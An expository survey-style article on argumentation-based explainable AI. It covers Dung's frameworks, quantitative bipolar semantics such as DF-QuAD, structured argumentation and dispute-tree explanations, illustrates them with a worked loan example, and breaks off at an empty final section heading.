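# Argumentation-based explainable AI: what the surveys show and where the approaches fall short

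## What does it mean to explain a decision with arguments?

Argumentation-based explainable AI explains a computer system's decision by laying out the considerations for and against it as a graph of arguments that attack or support one another. Formal rules determine which arguments stand. The approach combines explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods that help people understand what an AI system did and why, with computational argumentation, a branch of logic-based AI that studies how machines can reason with conflicting arguments. Some systems make decisions by weighing arguments and can show their own reasoning (an intrinsic explanation). For other models, a researcher has to build the graph afterwards (a post-hoc explanation).

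Most early AI systems ran on logic, so a person could follow the steps to a decision, according to *Argumentation and explainable artificial intelligence* (Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos, 2021). Over the two decades before that survey, systems that learn from data took over, and XAI became a field of its own because their steps were much harder to trace. An explanation can give a user grounds to trust the system, or it can help scientists understand how a model reaches its outputs. A persuasive explanation may win trust without matching anything the model computed, so researchers also measure faithfulness, which Rago, in *A Little of That Human Touch*, defines as how closely an explanation aligns with the model. Many XAI methods, SHAP among them, explain an output by giving each input feature a score. Argumentation instead offers a structure of reasons and replies.

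Part of the case for that structure comes from research on how people explain things to each other. Researchers in argumentation often rely on Tim Miller's 2019 review of work in philosophy and psychology, which Vassiliades and colleagues reduce to four conclusions. First, why-questions are contrastive, so a woman who asks why the bank refused her loan usually wants to know why it refused the loan rather than granting it. Second, people select a cause or two out of very many, with some bias. Third, explanations are social, because one person offers them to another. Fourth, causal links matter more to people than probabilities do. In a 1992 article on explanation in conversation, Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar argued for an argument model of explaining, and Rago credits them with the finding that most statements in explanations are argumentative. If they are right, people already use claims,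 objections and replies when they explain things. That is a reason to expect argument graphs to suit people, though hardly evidence that they do, and Rago concedes that user studies of XAI methods are scarce.

### Attacks and the grounded extension

The field's formal core comes from Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, which sets out to formalise the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". In its opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue. The first speaker blames the second's government for blocking negotiations by refusing to recognise the first speaker's government. The second replies that the refusal is mutual, and at this point neither can win. The first then adds that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there,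 the first speaker wins.

Dung's argumentation framework is a pair consisting of a set of arguments and a relation that lists which argument attacks which. It can be drawn as points joined by arrows. It leaves out everything else about these arguments, including what they are about and how good their evidence is.

Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and four arguments bear on the decision:

- *a*: grant the loan.
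- *b*: she missed two repayments. This attacks *a*.
- *c*: the bank caused the missed payments. This attacks *b*.
- *d*: her income is stable. This supports *a*.

Dung's framework represents only attacks, so we leave out the support from *d* to *a* for now. The arrows run from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a*, and *d* has no arrows to or from it.

Dung uses a short series of definitions to determine which of the four arguments a reasonable person should accept. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks itself or another member. An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set if the set attacks every attacker of that argument; later writers say that the set *defends* the argument. A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. The four loan arguments form sixteen possible sets, including the empty set. Ten are conflict-free, because *b* cannot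 be in the same set as *a* or *c*. Six are admissible: the empty set, {*c*}, {*d*}, {*c*, *d*}, {*a*, *c*} and {*a*, *c*, *d*}. The set {*a*} is not admissible because *b* attacks *a* and nothing in the set attacks *b*. The set {*b*} is not admissible because *c* attacks *b* and nothing in the set attacks *c*.

Admissible sets are positions that a person could hold without being refuted, and there are usually several. To get a single answer, Dung defines a function *F* that takes a set of arguments and returns every argument that the set defends. The *grounded extension* is the smallest set that *F* maps to itself, and for a finite graph one can find it by starting from nothing and applying *F* again and again:

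1. *F*(∅) = {*c*, *d*}. The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers, because they need no defence.
2. *F*({*c*, *d*}) = {*a*, *c*, *d*}. The only attacker of *a* is *b*, and *c* attacks *b*.
3. *F*({*a*, *c*, *d*}) = {*a*, *c*, *d*}. Nothing changes, so the procedure stops.

The grounded extension is {*a*, *c*, *d*}, so the bank should grant the loan. Without *c*, the first step gives {*b*, *d*}, the second gives the same set, and *a* stays outside. The procedure never removes an argument it has accepted, because a larger set still defends everything the smaller one did. The result doesn't depend on any choices made along the way, and every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which makes it convenient for explaining decisions.

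### Three labels

Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, presents the same idea in a form that is easier to work through by hand. Each argument gets one of three labels. It is *in* if all its attackers are out, *out* if at least one attacker is in, and *undecided* if neither condition holds. To find the labels that match the grounded extension, one first labels an argument *in* if it has no attackers or all its attackers are out. One then labels an argument *out* if an *in* argument attacks it, and repeats both steps until no more labels can be added. The remaining arguments are undecided. In the loan case, *c* and *d* are in and *b* is out after the first round, and *a* is in after the second. In Caminada's terms, *c* reinstates *a* by defeating its attacker *b*.

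The labels give more information than the extension alone. A list of accepted arguments simply omits *b*, while the labelling marks *b* as rejected, and the graph shows that an accepted argument attacks it. Caminada and Gabbay (2009), in *A Logical Account of Formal Argumentation*, prove that labellings that obey the rules for *in* and *out* correspond one to one with what Dung calls complete extensions, the conflict-free sets that contain exactly the arguments they defend. The grounded extension is the smallest of these.

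Arguments can end up undecided when they attack each other in a circle. Suppose the bank's engineers reply to the applicant with *e*, "the payment log shows no fault", so that *c* and *e* attack each other. Now only *d* lacks an attacker, and it defends no other argument. The grounded extension shrinks to {*d*}, and the other four arguments, including the loan, are undecided. Dung's *preferred* extensions are the admissible sets that cannot grow any further without ceasing to be admissible. There are two here, {*a*, *c*, *d*} and {*b*, *d*, *e*}, one for each side of the dispute. A semantics, in this literature, is the rule that determines which arguments to accept. Neither grounded nor preferred semantics settles whether to grant the loan, so someone has to decide in advance, as a matter of lending policy, how to treat an applicant whose case comes out undecided.

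Caminada gives a harder case. Bert calls Ernie unreliable, Ernie calls Elmo unreliable, and Elmo calls Bert unreliable. If Bert's argument is in, Ernie's is out, so Elmo's is in, which puts Bert's out. Starting with Bert's argument out also leads to a contradiction, so all three have to stay undecided. Dung's *stable* semantics requires the accepted arguments to attack every other argument, so it has no solution here. In the original four-argument loan case, the different semantics give the same result, because {*a*, *c*, *d*} is the only complete extension, the only preferred one and the only stable one.

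Dung thought that nobody could formally prove such a theory correct, so he supported it with examples. Several established systems for nonmonotonic reasoning (reasoning in which new information can overturn old conclusions) are special cases of the theory, as are solution concepts from game theory. These examples show that the definitions capture something general, but they don't address an important problem for explanation, which is that acceptance depends entirely on which arguments are in the graph. In the loan case, *c* is accepted because nobody has contested it. An applicant with no evidence that the bank was to blame would get the same result as one with a letter of apology from the branch manager.

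This abstractness is also why the framework is widely used. Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021) note in *Argumentative XAI* that an argument can represent a pixel in an image, a rule in a knowledge base, a filter inside a neural network or the final classification, and the same definitions apply.

### Support, weight and strength

A graph that has only attacks leaves out two features of the loan case. The applicant's stable income makes no difference to the outcome, since *a* is still accepted if *d* is deleted. The arguments also have no weight, so two missed repayments count as much as twenty.

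Bipolar frameworks account for the stable income by adding a second relation, support. Attacks alone cannot do this, because *c* defends *a* by removing an objection, whereas *d* gives a positive reason for *a*. Rago cites user studies by Sylwia Polberg and Anthony Hunter in which people also distinguished support from defence. The meaning of support is less settled than that of attack, and Vassiliades and colleagues describe several readings that give different results. On a "deductive" reading, anyone who accepts *d* must also accept *a*, so a stable income would be enough for a loan. On a "necessity" reading, accepting *a* requires accepting *d*. On a more modest reading, common where arguments have numerical strengths, support raises an argument's strength and attack lowers it.

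A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) consists of a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation, and a *base score* for each argument. The base score, usually between 0 and 1, is the argument's weight before the other arguments are considered. A formula then turns base scores into final strengths. *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) introduced one widely used formula, DF-QuAD (short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate"), for decisions in engineering design and online democracy. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) still uses it in its main experiments.

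DF-QuAD works in two steps. Write τ(*x*) for the base score of an argument *x* and σ(*x*) for its final strength. The first step combines all the attackers of *x* into one attacking force, and all its supporters into one supporting force:

$$v^-_x = 1-\prod_{y \text{ attacks } x}\bigl(1-\sigma(y)\bigr), \qquad v^+_x = 1-\prod_{y \text{ supports } x}\bigl(1-\sigma(y)\bigr)$$

If *x* has no attackers, the attacking force is 0, and likewise for supporters. Two attackers with strengths 0.5 and 0.6 combine into 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8, so each extra attacker adds something, but the total never passes 1. The second step compares the two forces and moves *x* away from its base score:

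$$\sigma(x)=\begin{cases}\tau(x)-\tau(x)\,\bigl(v^-_x-v^+_x\bigr) & \text{if } v^-_x \ge v^+_x\\[4pt] \tau(x)+\bigl(1-\tau(x)\bigr)\bigl(v^+_x-v^-_x\bigr) & \text{if } v^+_x > v^-_x\end{cases}$$

If support outweighs attack by 0.3, an argument's score rises 30% of the way from its base score to 1, and if attack outweighs support by 0.3, it falls 30% of the way from its base score to 0.

Suppose the loan arguments have base scores of 0.5 for *a*, 0.8 for *b*, 0.9 for *c* and 0.6 for *d*, and the bank grants any loan for which *a* ends above 0.5. The calculation starts with *c* and *d*, which keep their base scores because nothing attacks or supports them. *c* attacks *b*, the missed repayments, with a force of 0.9, and nothing supports *b*, so it falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08. *b* then attacks *a*, the loan, with a force of 0.08, while *d* supports it with 0.6. The difference is 0.52, so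 *a* rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.76 and the bank grants the loan.

Without *c*, the missed repayments keep their full score of 0.8, attack exceeds support by 0.2, and *a* drops to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so the bank refuses the loan. The contrastive explanation is that the bank granted the loan because it had caused the missed repayments itself, and would otherwise have refused. Any base score for *c* above 0.25 would lead to the same decision, because it pulls *b* below the 0.6 of *d*.

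The name "discontinuity-free" refers to a flaw in an older formula, QuAD. According to later work on its successors, an argument with very strong attackers and no supporters could have a strength of 0 under QuAD, and adding a single weak supporter could make it jump to a much higher value. DF-QuAD removes the jump, because a supporter of strength 0.01 can change the supporting force by at most 0.01. The two formulas can agree where no such jump arises. One of the 2016 examples is about whether a building management system or the occupants should control a room's ventilation, with every base score at 0.5. QuAD gives the management system 0.765625 and the occupants 0.5, and applying DF-QuAD to the same graph gives the same values.

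In DF-QuAD, a single attacker with strength 1 brings the attacking force to its maximum of 1, so adding more attackers changes nothing. The original version also requires a graph without cycles, because computing each strength requires other strengths to be computed first. In *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, Rago, Čyras and Toni later extended a version with all base scores set to 0.5 to graphs with cycles. They argued that a solution always exists, but only conjectured that it is unique.

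Other formulas are available, and the choice between them affects the result. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) describes a large and still growing range of them and gives, for each one it reviews, DF-QuAD included, an example of a weakness. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), which concerns decisions by language models, sets DF-QuAD beside a formula called quadratic energy. That formula adds up the strengths of the supporters, subtracts the strengths of the attackers, and calls the result *z*. The argument then moves by a fraction *z*²/(1 + *z*²) of the way towards 1 if *z* is positive, or towards 0 if it is negative. Here is the loan case under grounded semantics and both formulas, with the same base scores throughout:

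| Arguments present | Grounded semantics | Strength of *a*, DF-QuAD | Strength of *a*, quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *a* accepted | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| *a*, *b*, *d* | *a* rejected | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* accepted | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| *a*, *b* | *a* rejected | 0.10 | 0.30 |

With all four arguments present, every method favours granting the loan, but the margin is comfortable under DF-QuAD and narrow under quadratic energy. If the base score of *d* drops from 0.6 to 0.3, *a* ends at 0.61 under DF-QuAD, so the bank lends, but at 0.49 under quadratic energy, so the bank refuses. The third row, which leaves out the stable income, also differs from Dung's treatment. Grounded semantics still accepts the loan because *c* defeats the only objection, but under both numerical formulas *a* ends below 0.5, because the weakened attack still lowers its score and no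 support remains to offset it.

The graph of all four arguments is the same whatever formula and base scores the bank uses, so an applicant who sees only that graph cannot tell whether the decision was close. To check the decision, she would also need the base scores, the formula and the threshold. The base scores come from outside the framework. Rago mentions votes on social media and the sentiment of film reviews as sources.

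### Arguments with an inside

Base scores let a designer give a weak excuse a low weight, but they don't show what supports the excuse or where a critic could attack it. Structured argumentation shows both by building each argument from rules and premises. In assumption-based argumentation (ABA), as *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* describes it, an argument uses rules to deduce a claim from assumptions. Every assumption has a *contrary*, and one argument attacks another by deducing the contrary of an assumption that the other one uses. In the loan case, *b* might combine "she missed two repayments" with the assumption "the missed payments were her fault" to deduce "she is unreliable". This attacks the argument for the loan, which assumes that she is reliable. The contrary of "the missed payments were her fault" is "the missed payments were the bank's fault", and *c* attacks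 *b* by deducing this contrary from a failure in the payment system. If *c* uses only established facts and rules, no argument can attack it, so a designer who wants to leave room for doubt has to add an assumption, for instance that the report of the failure is accurate.

ASPIC+, a second framework, distinguishes strict rules, whose premises guarantee the conclusion, from defeasible rules, whose premises only create a presumption. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* describes attacks on an uncertain premise, on the conclusion of a defeasible step, and on the step itself. If the applicant says that she never missed a payment, she attacks a premise, and the attack fails if the bank ranks its own records above her word. If she says that the bank caused the missed payments, she instead attacks the step from "missed" to "unreliable". This kind of attack, called undercutting, succeeds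 whatever the ranking. Defeasible logic programming (DeLP) also builds arguments from strict and defeasible rules, and it evaluates them with a tree of attacks and counter-attacks, similar to the dispute trees that many explanations use. Both ABA and ASPIC+ produce arguments and attacks that can be evaluated with Dung's definitions, using the same procedure that gave {*a*, *c*, *d*}.

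## What do the surveys cover, and how do they sort the field?

By 2021 researchers had used argument graphs to explain film recommendations, court cases, medical advice and machine schedules, and two surveys that year tried to classify the work. Vassiliades and colleagues sorted it by purpose and field of application. Čyras and colleagues, who presented their survey at the IJCAI conference, sorted it mainly by how the graph relates to the system it explains.

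The two surveys can group the same work differently. Vassiliades and colleagues discuss two systems under decision-making: a 2009 method by Leila Amgoud and Henri Prade for choosing between options, and a 2018 recommender system by Rago, Oana Cocarascu and Francesca Toni. Čyras and colleagues put them in quite different categories, because Amgoud and Prade's method uses arguments to make the choice, while the recommender predicts ratings in another way and its graph only approximates that calculation.

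### Sorting by purpose and field

Vassiliades and colleagues distinguish three purposes for argumentation. In decision-making, a system weighs arguments for and against several options and picks one, as the bank does with the loan. Justification defends a single claim. The survey defines it as explaining an argument to make it more convincing to the other side. One way to do this is to rank arguments by the values or sources behind them. If one broadcaster forecasts sun and another forecasts rain, a person who trusts the first more can accept its forecast. In dialogue, the system explains itself over several turns. For example, one system for patients with several chronic illnesses lets the patient ask why it recommends a treatment. Research on such dialogues is older than Dung's theory. Dung's graphs don't record who replies to whom, so Henry Prakken had to add rules for this.

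The definition of justification is weak because a convincing defence of an answer need not describe how the system reached it. Vassiliades and colleagues summarise a 2005 survey of case-based reasoning (solving a problem by comparing it with past ones) in which Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt list transparency, meaning how the system reached its answer, separately from justification, meaning why the answer is a good one. But Vassiliades and colleagues don't use this distinction to sort systems, so a reader can learn from their classification that a medical system justifies its advice, but not whether the justification matches the computation behind it.

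A large table in the survey crosses purpose with field. It adds a fourth column, argument classification, which takes in software that finds or labels arguments in text. Counting the entries gives these totals:

| Field | Decision-making | Justification | Dialogue | Argument classification | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 5 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| Law | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| General purpose | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
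| Medicine | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Robotics | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Semantic Web | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| All | 22 | 23 | 16 | 13 | 74 |

(The Semantic Web is a set of standards for publishing data on the web in a form that software can reason with.)

The work does span many fields, but the survey's total of 74 is not a count of explainable systems. Five of the 13 entries on justification in security come from one group, led by Erisa Karafili, and three from another. Both groups work mostly on identifying who was behind a cyber-attack. Vassiliades and colleagues note that the second group's studies are among the few tested on real attacks. In those tests, argumentation reduced the number of suspects an analyst had to consider. The entry for decision-making in law is a review article. Vassiliades and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the robotics work uses arguments without following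 the formal rules of an argumentation framework.

Vassiliades and colleagues cover machine learning in a separate part of the survey and conclude that argumentation can link learned models with explanation. About half of the studies there instead use learning to help with argumentation. They train models to find statements on the web that support or attack a claim, to predict whether one text attacks another, or to pick the argument most likely to convince somebody. These models are useful for building graphs, but they don't explain what a learned model did. A few studies come closer. In one, a neural network picks out the most informative features of a mushroom, and an argumentation framework then decides whether the mushroom is poisonous. In another, Ioannis Mollas and colleagues use arguments to find the untruthful parts of an explanation that another method produced.

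### Sorting by how the graph relates to the system

Čyras and colleagues sort approaches mainly by whether the system being explained already reasons with arguments. If it does, the explanation is intrinsic, and if not, it is post-hoc. They call a post-hoc explanation *complete* when the graph represents the whole system, and *approximate* when the mapping from system to graph leaves something out.

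The loan case can illustrate all of these. If the bank's software decides by computing the graph's grounded extension, the graph is an intrinsic explanation. Suppose instead that the software's only rule is to grant the loan unless the applicant missed repayments through her own fault. A researcher could translate that rule into a graph that contains *b* whenever she missed repayments and *c* whenever the bank caused her to miss them.

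- If she missed no repayments, nothing attacks *a*, and both the graph and the rule grant the loan.
- If she missed some and the bank was not to blame, *b* defeats *a*, and both refuse.
- If she missed some and the bank was to blame, *c* defeats *b*, and both grant the loan.

The rule distinguishes no other cases, so the graph is complete. Now suppose the software is a neural network that also takes income into account, and that it refuses a low-income applicant even when the bank caused the missed payments. Under the same graph, she would get the loan, so the graph only approximates this software.

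Even a complete graph can leave out how the system works. Xiuyi Fan's 2018 planning method, which the survey covers, translates a planning problem into assumption-based argumentation so that extensions correspond to the problem's solutions. Such a graph can show why a plan is a solution, but not how a planner found that plan or why the planner returned it when several others would have worked.

Čyras and colleagues warn that the boundaries between their categories are not crisp. One approach they count as intrinsic recommends films by computing strengths in a QBAF, but it first has to extract that QBAF from written reviews using natural language processing. The QBAF explains how the opinions add up, but not how the language processing derived them from the reviews. A more basic limit is that intrinsic explanations only work for tasks that someone can state as arguments.

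The survey lists 24 approaches by the kind of system they explain:

| What the approach explains | Intrinsic | Complete post-hoc | Approximate post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Classifiers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Probabilistic methods | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision-making | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Knowledge-based systems | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Planning and scheduling | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Logic programming | 0 | 3 | 0 |
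| All | 9 | 9 | 6 |

Only six of the 24 concern classifiers or probabilistic methods, the two categories closest to modern machine learning. Two of the six are classifiers that themselves use argumentation to make decisions. One explains PageRank, the algorithm that scores web pages by the links between them, and one explains Bayesian networks, which are graphs of conditional probabilities. The other two give approximate explanations of neural networks.

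The nine complete approaches are almost all in the lower half of the table. Eight explain logic programs, planning and scheduling problems, decision models or a knowledge base, and the ninth explains PageRank. In all nine, people had already written the system as rules, constraints or a formula, and the graph puts it into a form that may be easier to follow. So in 2021 researchers could guarantee an exact match for systems that an expert could already inspect, but they had only the two approximate methods for neural networks.

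The choice of framework divides the approaches in a similar way. Seventeen of the 24 use only attacks, either in Dung's abstract form or in a structured framework such as ABA, ASPIC+ or DeLP. The other seven add support or further relations, and six of these explain recommender systems, classifiers or probabilistic methods. This makes sense because each input to a recommender can raise or lower the predicted rating, which is easier to represent with both support and attack than with attack alone. Explaining a logic program mostly means showing which conclusions survive, and Dung's definitions already cover that.

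Čyras and colleagues chose representative approaches, so these counts don't measure shares of the field. Ten of the 24 approaches come from papers co-written by at least one of the survey's five authors, as do four of the six for classifiers and probabilistic methods. A different team might have picked other examples. Still, the authors had good reason to feature work on machine learning, and they describe the use of argumentation there as sparse.

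A second list in the survey covers 21 works on how to extract an explanation from a graph. The methods include showing part of the graph, naming an extension, and pointing out a change that would reverse the verdict. Eight of the works use the most common method, a dialogue between a proponent and an opponent. Both surveys cover dialogue, but Vassiliades and colleagues treat it as a kind of problem to solve, while Čyras and colleagues treat it as a format for presenting the answer.

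### What both surveys leave open

Both teams think that argumentation suits explanation because people explain things to one another by arguing, and that it could do the most good in machine learning. Vassiliades and colleagues think it "becomes clear" that argumentation can connect machine learning with explanation, while Čyras and colleagues leave this to future research. The evidence in both surveys supports the second view better.

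Each survey also leaves out something the other covers. Vassiliades and colleagues don't record whether an explanation matches the system. Čyras and colleagues don't cover fields of application, or approaches that use arguments informally and have no semantics. Both teams selected representative studies, so we can't tell from either survey how common any approach is or how often it fails.

One of the two gaps Vassiliades and colleagues name is common-sense knowledge, the unstated background that people use to see exceptions. They describe a household robot that recommends tea when asked for a Coca-Cola, because it has information that the user is diabetic and has already had a lot of sugar that day. The robot resolves the conflict with a rule that more specific information takes priority. Researchers had tried to supply this background through preferences between rules, text analysis and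 public knowledge graphs. Only one study, the survey authors' own preliminary work, had begun to define what a common-sense argument would be. Guerraoui, Reisert and colleagues (2023), in *Teach Me How to Improve My Argumentation Skills*, reviewed software that gives students feedback on their arguments and noted the same gap. They also pointed out that programs that grade arguments often can't explain their grades, a problem neither 2021 survey discusses.

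The other gap is causality. A causal explanation would trace the steps that led to a decision and show why the alternatives were rejected. This gap is awkward because Miller's review emphasizes causal links. Vassiliades and colleagues found hardly any work on causal explanation apart from a 2019 paper by Anna Collins, Daniele Magazzeni and Simon Parsons on explaining plans. Čyras and colleagues list the same paper and call its steps preliminary.

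Liu, Shao and Liao (2026) take up part of this problem in *Beyond But-for Test*. Under the but-for test, the simplest test of causation, something is a cause if the result would have been different without it. The paper shows that this test can go wrong in an argument graph when removing one argument allows another to produce the same result. Suppose the bank has a policy, *f*, of overlooking a customer's first two lapses, which would also defeat the objection *b*. The policy doesn't apply when the bank was at fault, so *c* attacks *f*. As things stand, *c* is accepted, *f* and *b* are rejected, and the applicant gets her loan. Without *c*, *f* would be accepted and defeat *b*, and she would still get her loan. By the but-for test, the bank's fault made no difference, although *c* is the argument that defeated the objection.

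Their remedy is to change the suspected cause while holding other arguments at their actual labels. If *f* stays rejected and *c* becomes rejected too, nothing defeats *b*, so *b* is accepted and the loan fails. The method therefore identifies *c* as a cause. It finds causes only among arguments, which is narrower than what Vassiliades and colleagues wanted. Somebody has to determine whether the bank really caused the missed payments before putting *c* in the graph.

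Čyras and colleagues have a different list of gaps:

- **Properties of explanations.** Researchers had studied the formal properties of argumentation frameworks at length, but had paid much less attention to those of the explanations they draw from them. A few had proved that a graph matches its system exactly. Most of the qualities that the wider XAI literature asks for had had little attention.
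- **Computation.** A post-hoc explanation needs two computations, one to extract a graph from the model and one to extract an explanation from the graph. Some cases are known to be fast, including the grounded extension, which the two case-based classifiers in the table use. Nobody had studied the costs systematically.
- **Machine learning.** The survey proposes reinterpreting existing methods as argumentation. SHAP, for instance, already identifies features that count for and against an output. Counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the input that would have changed the output, resemble explanations that name a change to the graph.

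### Do the surveys show that people trust these explanations?

Vassiliades and colleagues write that explaining by argumentation makes a system "friendlier and more trustworthy to the user", but they cite no experiment for this. They point to the large number of studies and systems, which they take as proof of argumentation's importance to XAI. That number shows that researchers find the approach attractive, but users may not. Čyras and colleagues are more careful. They mention early work on trust and on how much a person can take in, and they say that for some properties "experiments with human users may be needed".

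Other reviews have since repeated the stronger claim. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, credit Vassiliades and colleagues with "showing" that argumentative reasoning is a powerful foundation for transparent and persuasive explanations, but a literature survey without user data can't show that. Prajescu and Confalonieri themselves argue that argumentation suits law because lawyers argue from rules that have exceptions, cite precedents against each other and appeal to values, and a person who loses may contest the decision. After comparing explanations based on examples, rules and arguments, they conclude that argumentation is best placed to meet legal demands for transparency. They also list validation in courts as future work, so their conclusion is about how well the formalism matches legal reasoning and is little evidence of how judges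 or defendants would respond.

In the earlier survey, Vassiliades and colleagues write that EU regulation requires any system whose decisions can affect people's lives to be able to explain them. Prajescu and Confalonieri point out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation suggests a right to an explanation but never states one. It requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" and lets people challenge certain automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act makes the right explicit, but only for high-risk systems.

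### Other reviews

*Argumentation Theoretical Frameworks for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Demollin, Shaheen and colleagues, 2020) discusses four frameworks and separates system-centred explainable AI, which generates explanations of what a system decided, from user-centred explainable AI, which studies how people receive them. Both 2021 surveys are mostly system-centred. Čyras and colleagues classify graphs by their relation to a model, Vassiliades and colleagues classify systems by the job they do, and neither survey has a category for what a user understood. Reviews of medical uses follow much the same scheme as Vassiliades and colleagues, with decision-making, explanation and dialogue as their headings.

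Antonis Kakas and Loizos Michael also published a survey in 2020, which Vassiliades and colleagues summarise. It presents argumentation and abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, as a natural basis for machine learning that people can follow. This is a proposal for building future models, so it belongs with the intrinsic approaches. It offers little help to someone who wants to know why an already trained network refused a loan.

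Rago, who co-wrote the Čyras survey, published an overview in 2024 that centres on his own group's method. The method extracts a graph from a model, then turns it into an explanation in whatever format suits the user. He argues that splitting the work this way could give people the same style of explanation from very different models, which might also suit regulators. He reports encouraging results for comprehension and trust from user studies on film recommendations, but still counts validating argumentation's claimed benefits with users among the main challenges. Others include getting the necessary knowledge into the systems, making them work at scale, and deploying them widely outside the laboratory.

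By then the machine-learning gap had narrowed a little. Rago lists methods for neural networks, Bayesian classifiers and models built from decision trees. *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024) cites further work published after the two surveys, including a 2023 method that uses bipolar argumentation to explain random forests (large collections of decision trees) and a 2022 application to gynaecological cancer. But most of the graphs for neural networks represented older designs, namely multi-layer perceptrons (plain layered networks) and convolutional networks (often used for images). Rago knew of none for the transformer, the design behind large language models. He suggested it might be simpler to leave the language model unchanged and put an explainable, argumentation-based wrapper around it.

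## How does an argument graph become an explanation?

Suppose the bank's software has computed the grounded extension {*a*, *c*, *d*}, and the applicant asks why she got the loan. In *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, Borg and Bex (2024) object that replying "*a* belongs to the extension" only spells out what "accepted" means and gives no reasons. Showing her the whole extension is little better, because it includes *d*, her stable income, which has no effect on *a* in a graph that records only attacks. An explanation has to pick out the arguments that matter to the one she asked about, which this literature calls the topic argument.

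### Keeping only what defends the topic

Fan and Toni (2015), in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, make this selection using a broad notion of defence. One argument *defends* another if it attacks one of the other's attackers, or if a chain of such defences links the two. Every argument also defends itself. A set is *related admissible* if it is admissible and contains an argument, called its topic, that all its members defend. An explanation of an argument is any related admissible set with that argument as its topic.

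{*a*, *c*} and {*a*, *c*, *d*} are the only admissible sets in the loan graph that contain *a*. The larger one fails the new test because *d* doesn't defend *a*. The explanation is therefore {*a*, *c*}, meaning she got the loan because the bank caused the missed payments.

Dropping *d* is right for this graph, but if the bank's graph also had an arrow of support from *d* to *a*, her income would be a reason for the loan, and an explanation that omitted it would mislead her. Fan and Toni's definition covers only attacks, not support.

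An argument can have several explanations. In Fan and Toni's example, somebody choosing where to stay in London prefers student accommodation, which is cheap and quiet. Two objections attack this choice: why not the John Howard Hotel, and why not the Ritz? "Neither hotel is cheap" answers both. "The John Howard isn't quiet" answers the first, and "the Ritz is full" answers the second. The choice together with "neither hotel is cheap" is an explanation, and so is the choice together with the other two answers. Fan and Toni call both explanations *compact*, because nothing can be dropped from either. They call the one with the fewest arguments *minimal*. The choice together with all three answers is *verbose*, because no more arguments can be added to it. The argument that London has good public transport is also true, but it never appears in an explanation of the choice.

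### Dispute trees

To find such sets, Fan and Toni use dispute trees, in which an imaginary proponent defends the topic against an imaginary opponent. For the loan, the tree grows as follows:

1. The proponent puts forward *a* at the root.
2. The opponent replies with every argument that attacks *a*. There is only one, *b*, the missed repayments.
3. The proponent answers *b* with one argument that attacks it, *c*.
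4. The opponent looks for an attacker of *c* and finds none, so the tree ends.

The opponent has to raise every possible attack, while the proponent needs only one answer to each. The proponent wins if every attack has an answer and no argument appears on both sides. Fan and Toni call such a tree admissible. The proponent's arguments here are *a* and *c*, the same set as before. In the accommodation example, the proponent can answer each of the two objections in two ways, which gives four winning trees. The smallest uses "neither hotel is cheap" to answer both objections.

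A tree is easy to turn into a conversation. The software tells a loan officer that the applicant should get her loan. The officer objects that she missed two repayments, the software replies that the bank caused her to miss them, and the officer has no further objection. In a larger graph, the officer could choose which objection to raise, and the software would need to show only that branch. A dialogue also includes the rejected argument *b*, which the set {*a*, *c*} leaves out. Without *b*, it is hard to see why the bank's fault was relevant.

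Fan and Toni prove three things that make these trees useful:

- An argument has an explanation exactly when it belongs to some admissible set, so the method never fails on an argument that grounded, preferred or stable semantics accepts.
- The proponent's arguments in a winning tree always form an explanation, and every explanation contains the proponent's arguments from some winning tree.
- Every argument the proponent uses defends the topic, because each one answers an attack on something the proponent said earlier.

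These results are about the graph, so they hold even when the graph poorly represents the system that made the decision.

They also don't show that the topic ought to be accepted. The engineers' reply *e*, that the payment log shows no fault, attacks *c*, and *c* attacks *e*. In the tree for *a*, the opponent now answers *c* with *e*, the proponent answers *e* with *c*, and this goes on forever. The definition allows infinite trees, and the proponent wins this one because every attack has an answer and the two sides use different arguments. But a proponent of *b* can win in the same way by using *e* against *c*. The software could then give a correct explanation for the loan and another for the objection to it.

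A bank that uses grounded semantics avoids this by requiring a finite tree. In a finite winning tree, each branch ends with an unattacked argument of the proponent's, and the grounded extension contains every unattacked argument. It also contains the proponent's earlier arguments, because it defends each of them in turn, back to the root.

Fan and Toni extend their definitions to assumption-based argumentation, where an explanation can be a set of assumptions instead of a set of arguments. Such an explanation is shorter, but it can leave out an important reason. Suppose the argument for the loan depends on the assumption that the applicant is reliable, and the argument that the bank was at fault uses only established facts. The explanation is then just "she is reliable", and it omits the bank's fault because that argument contains no assumptions.

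### Explanations that survive new arguments

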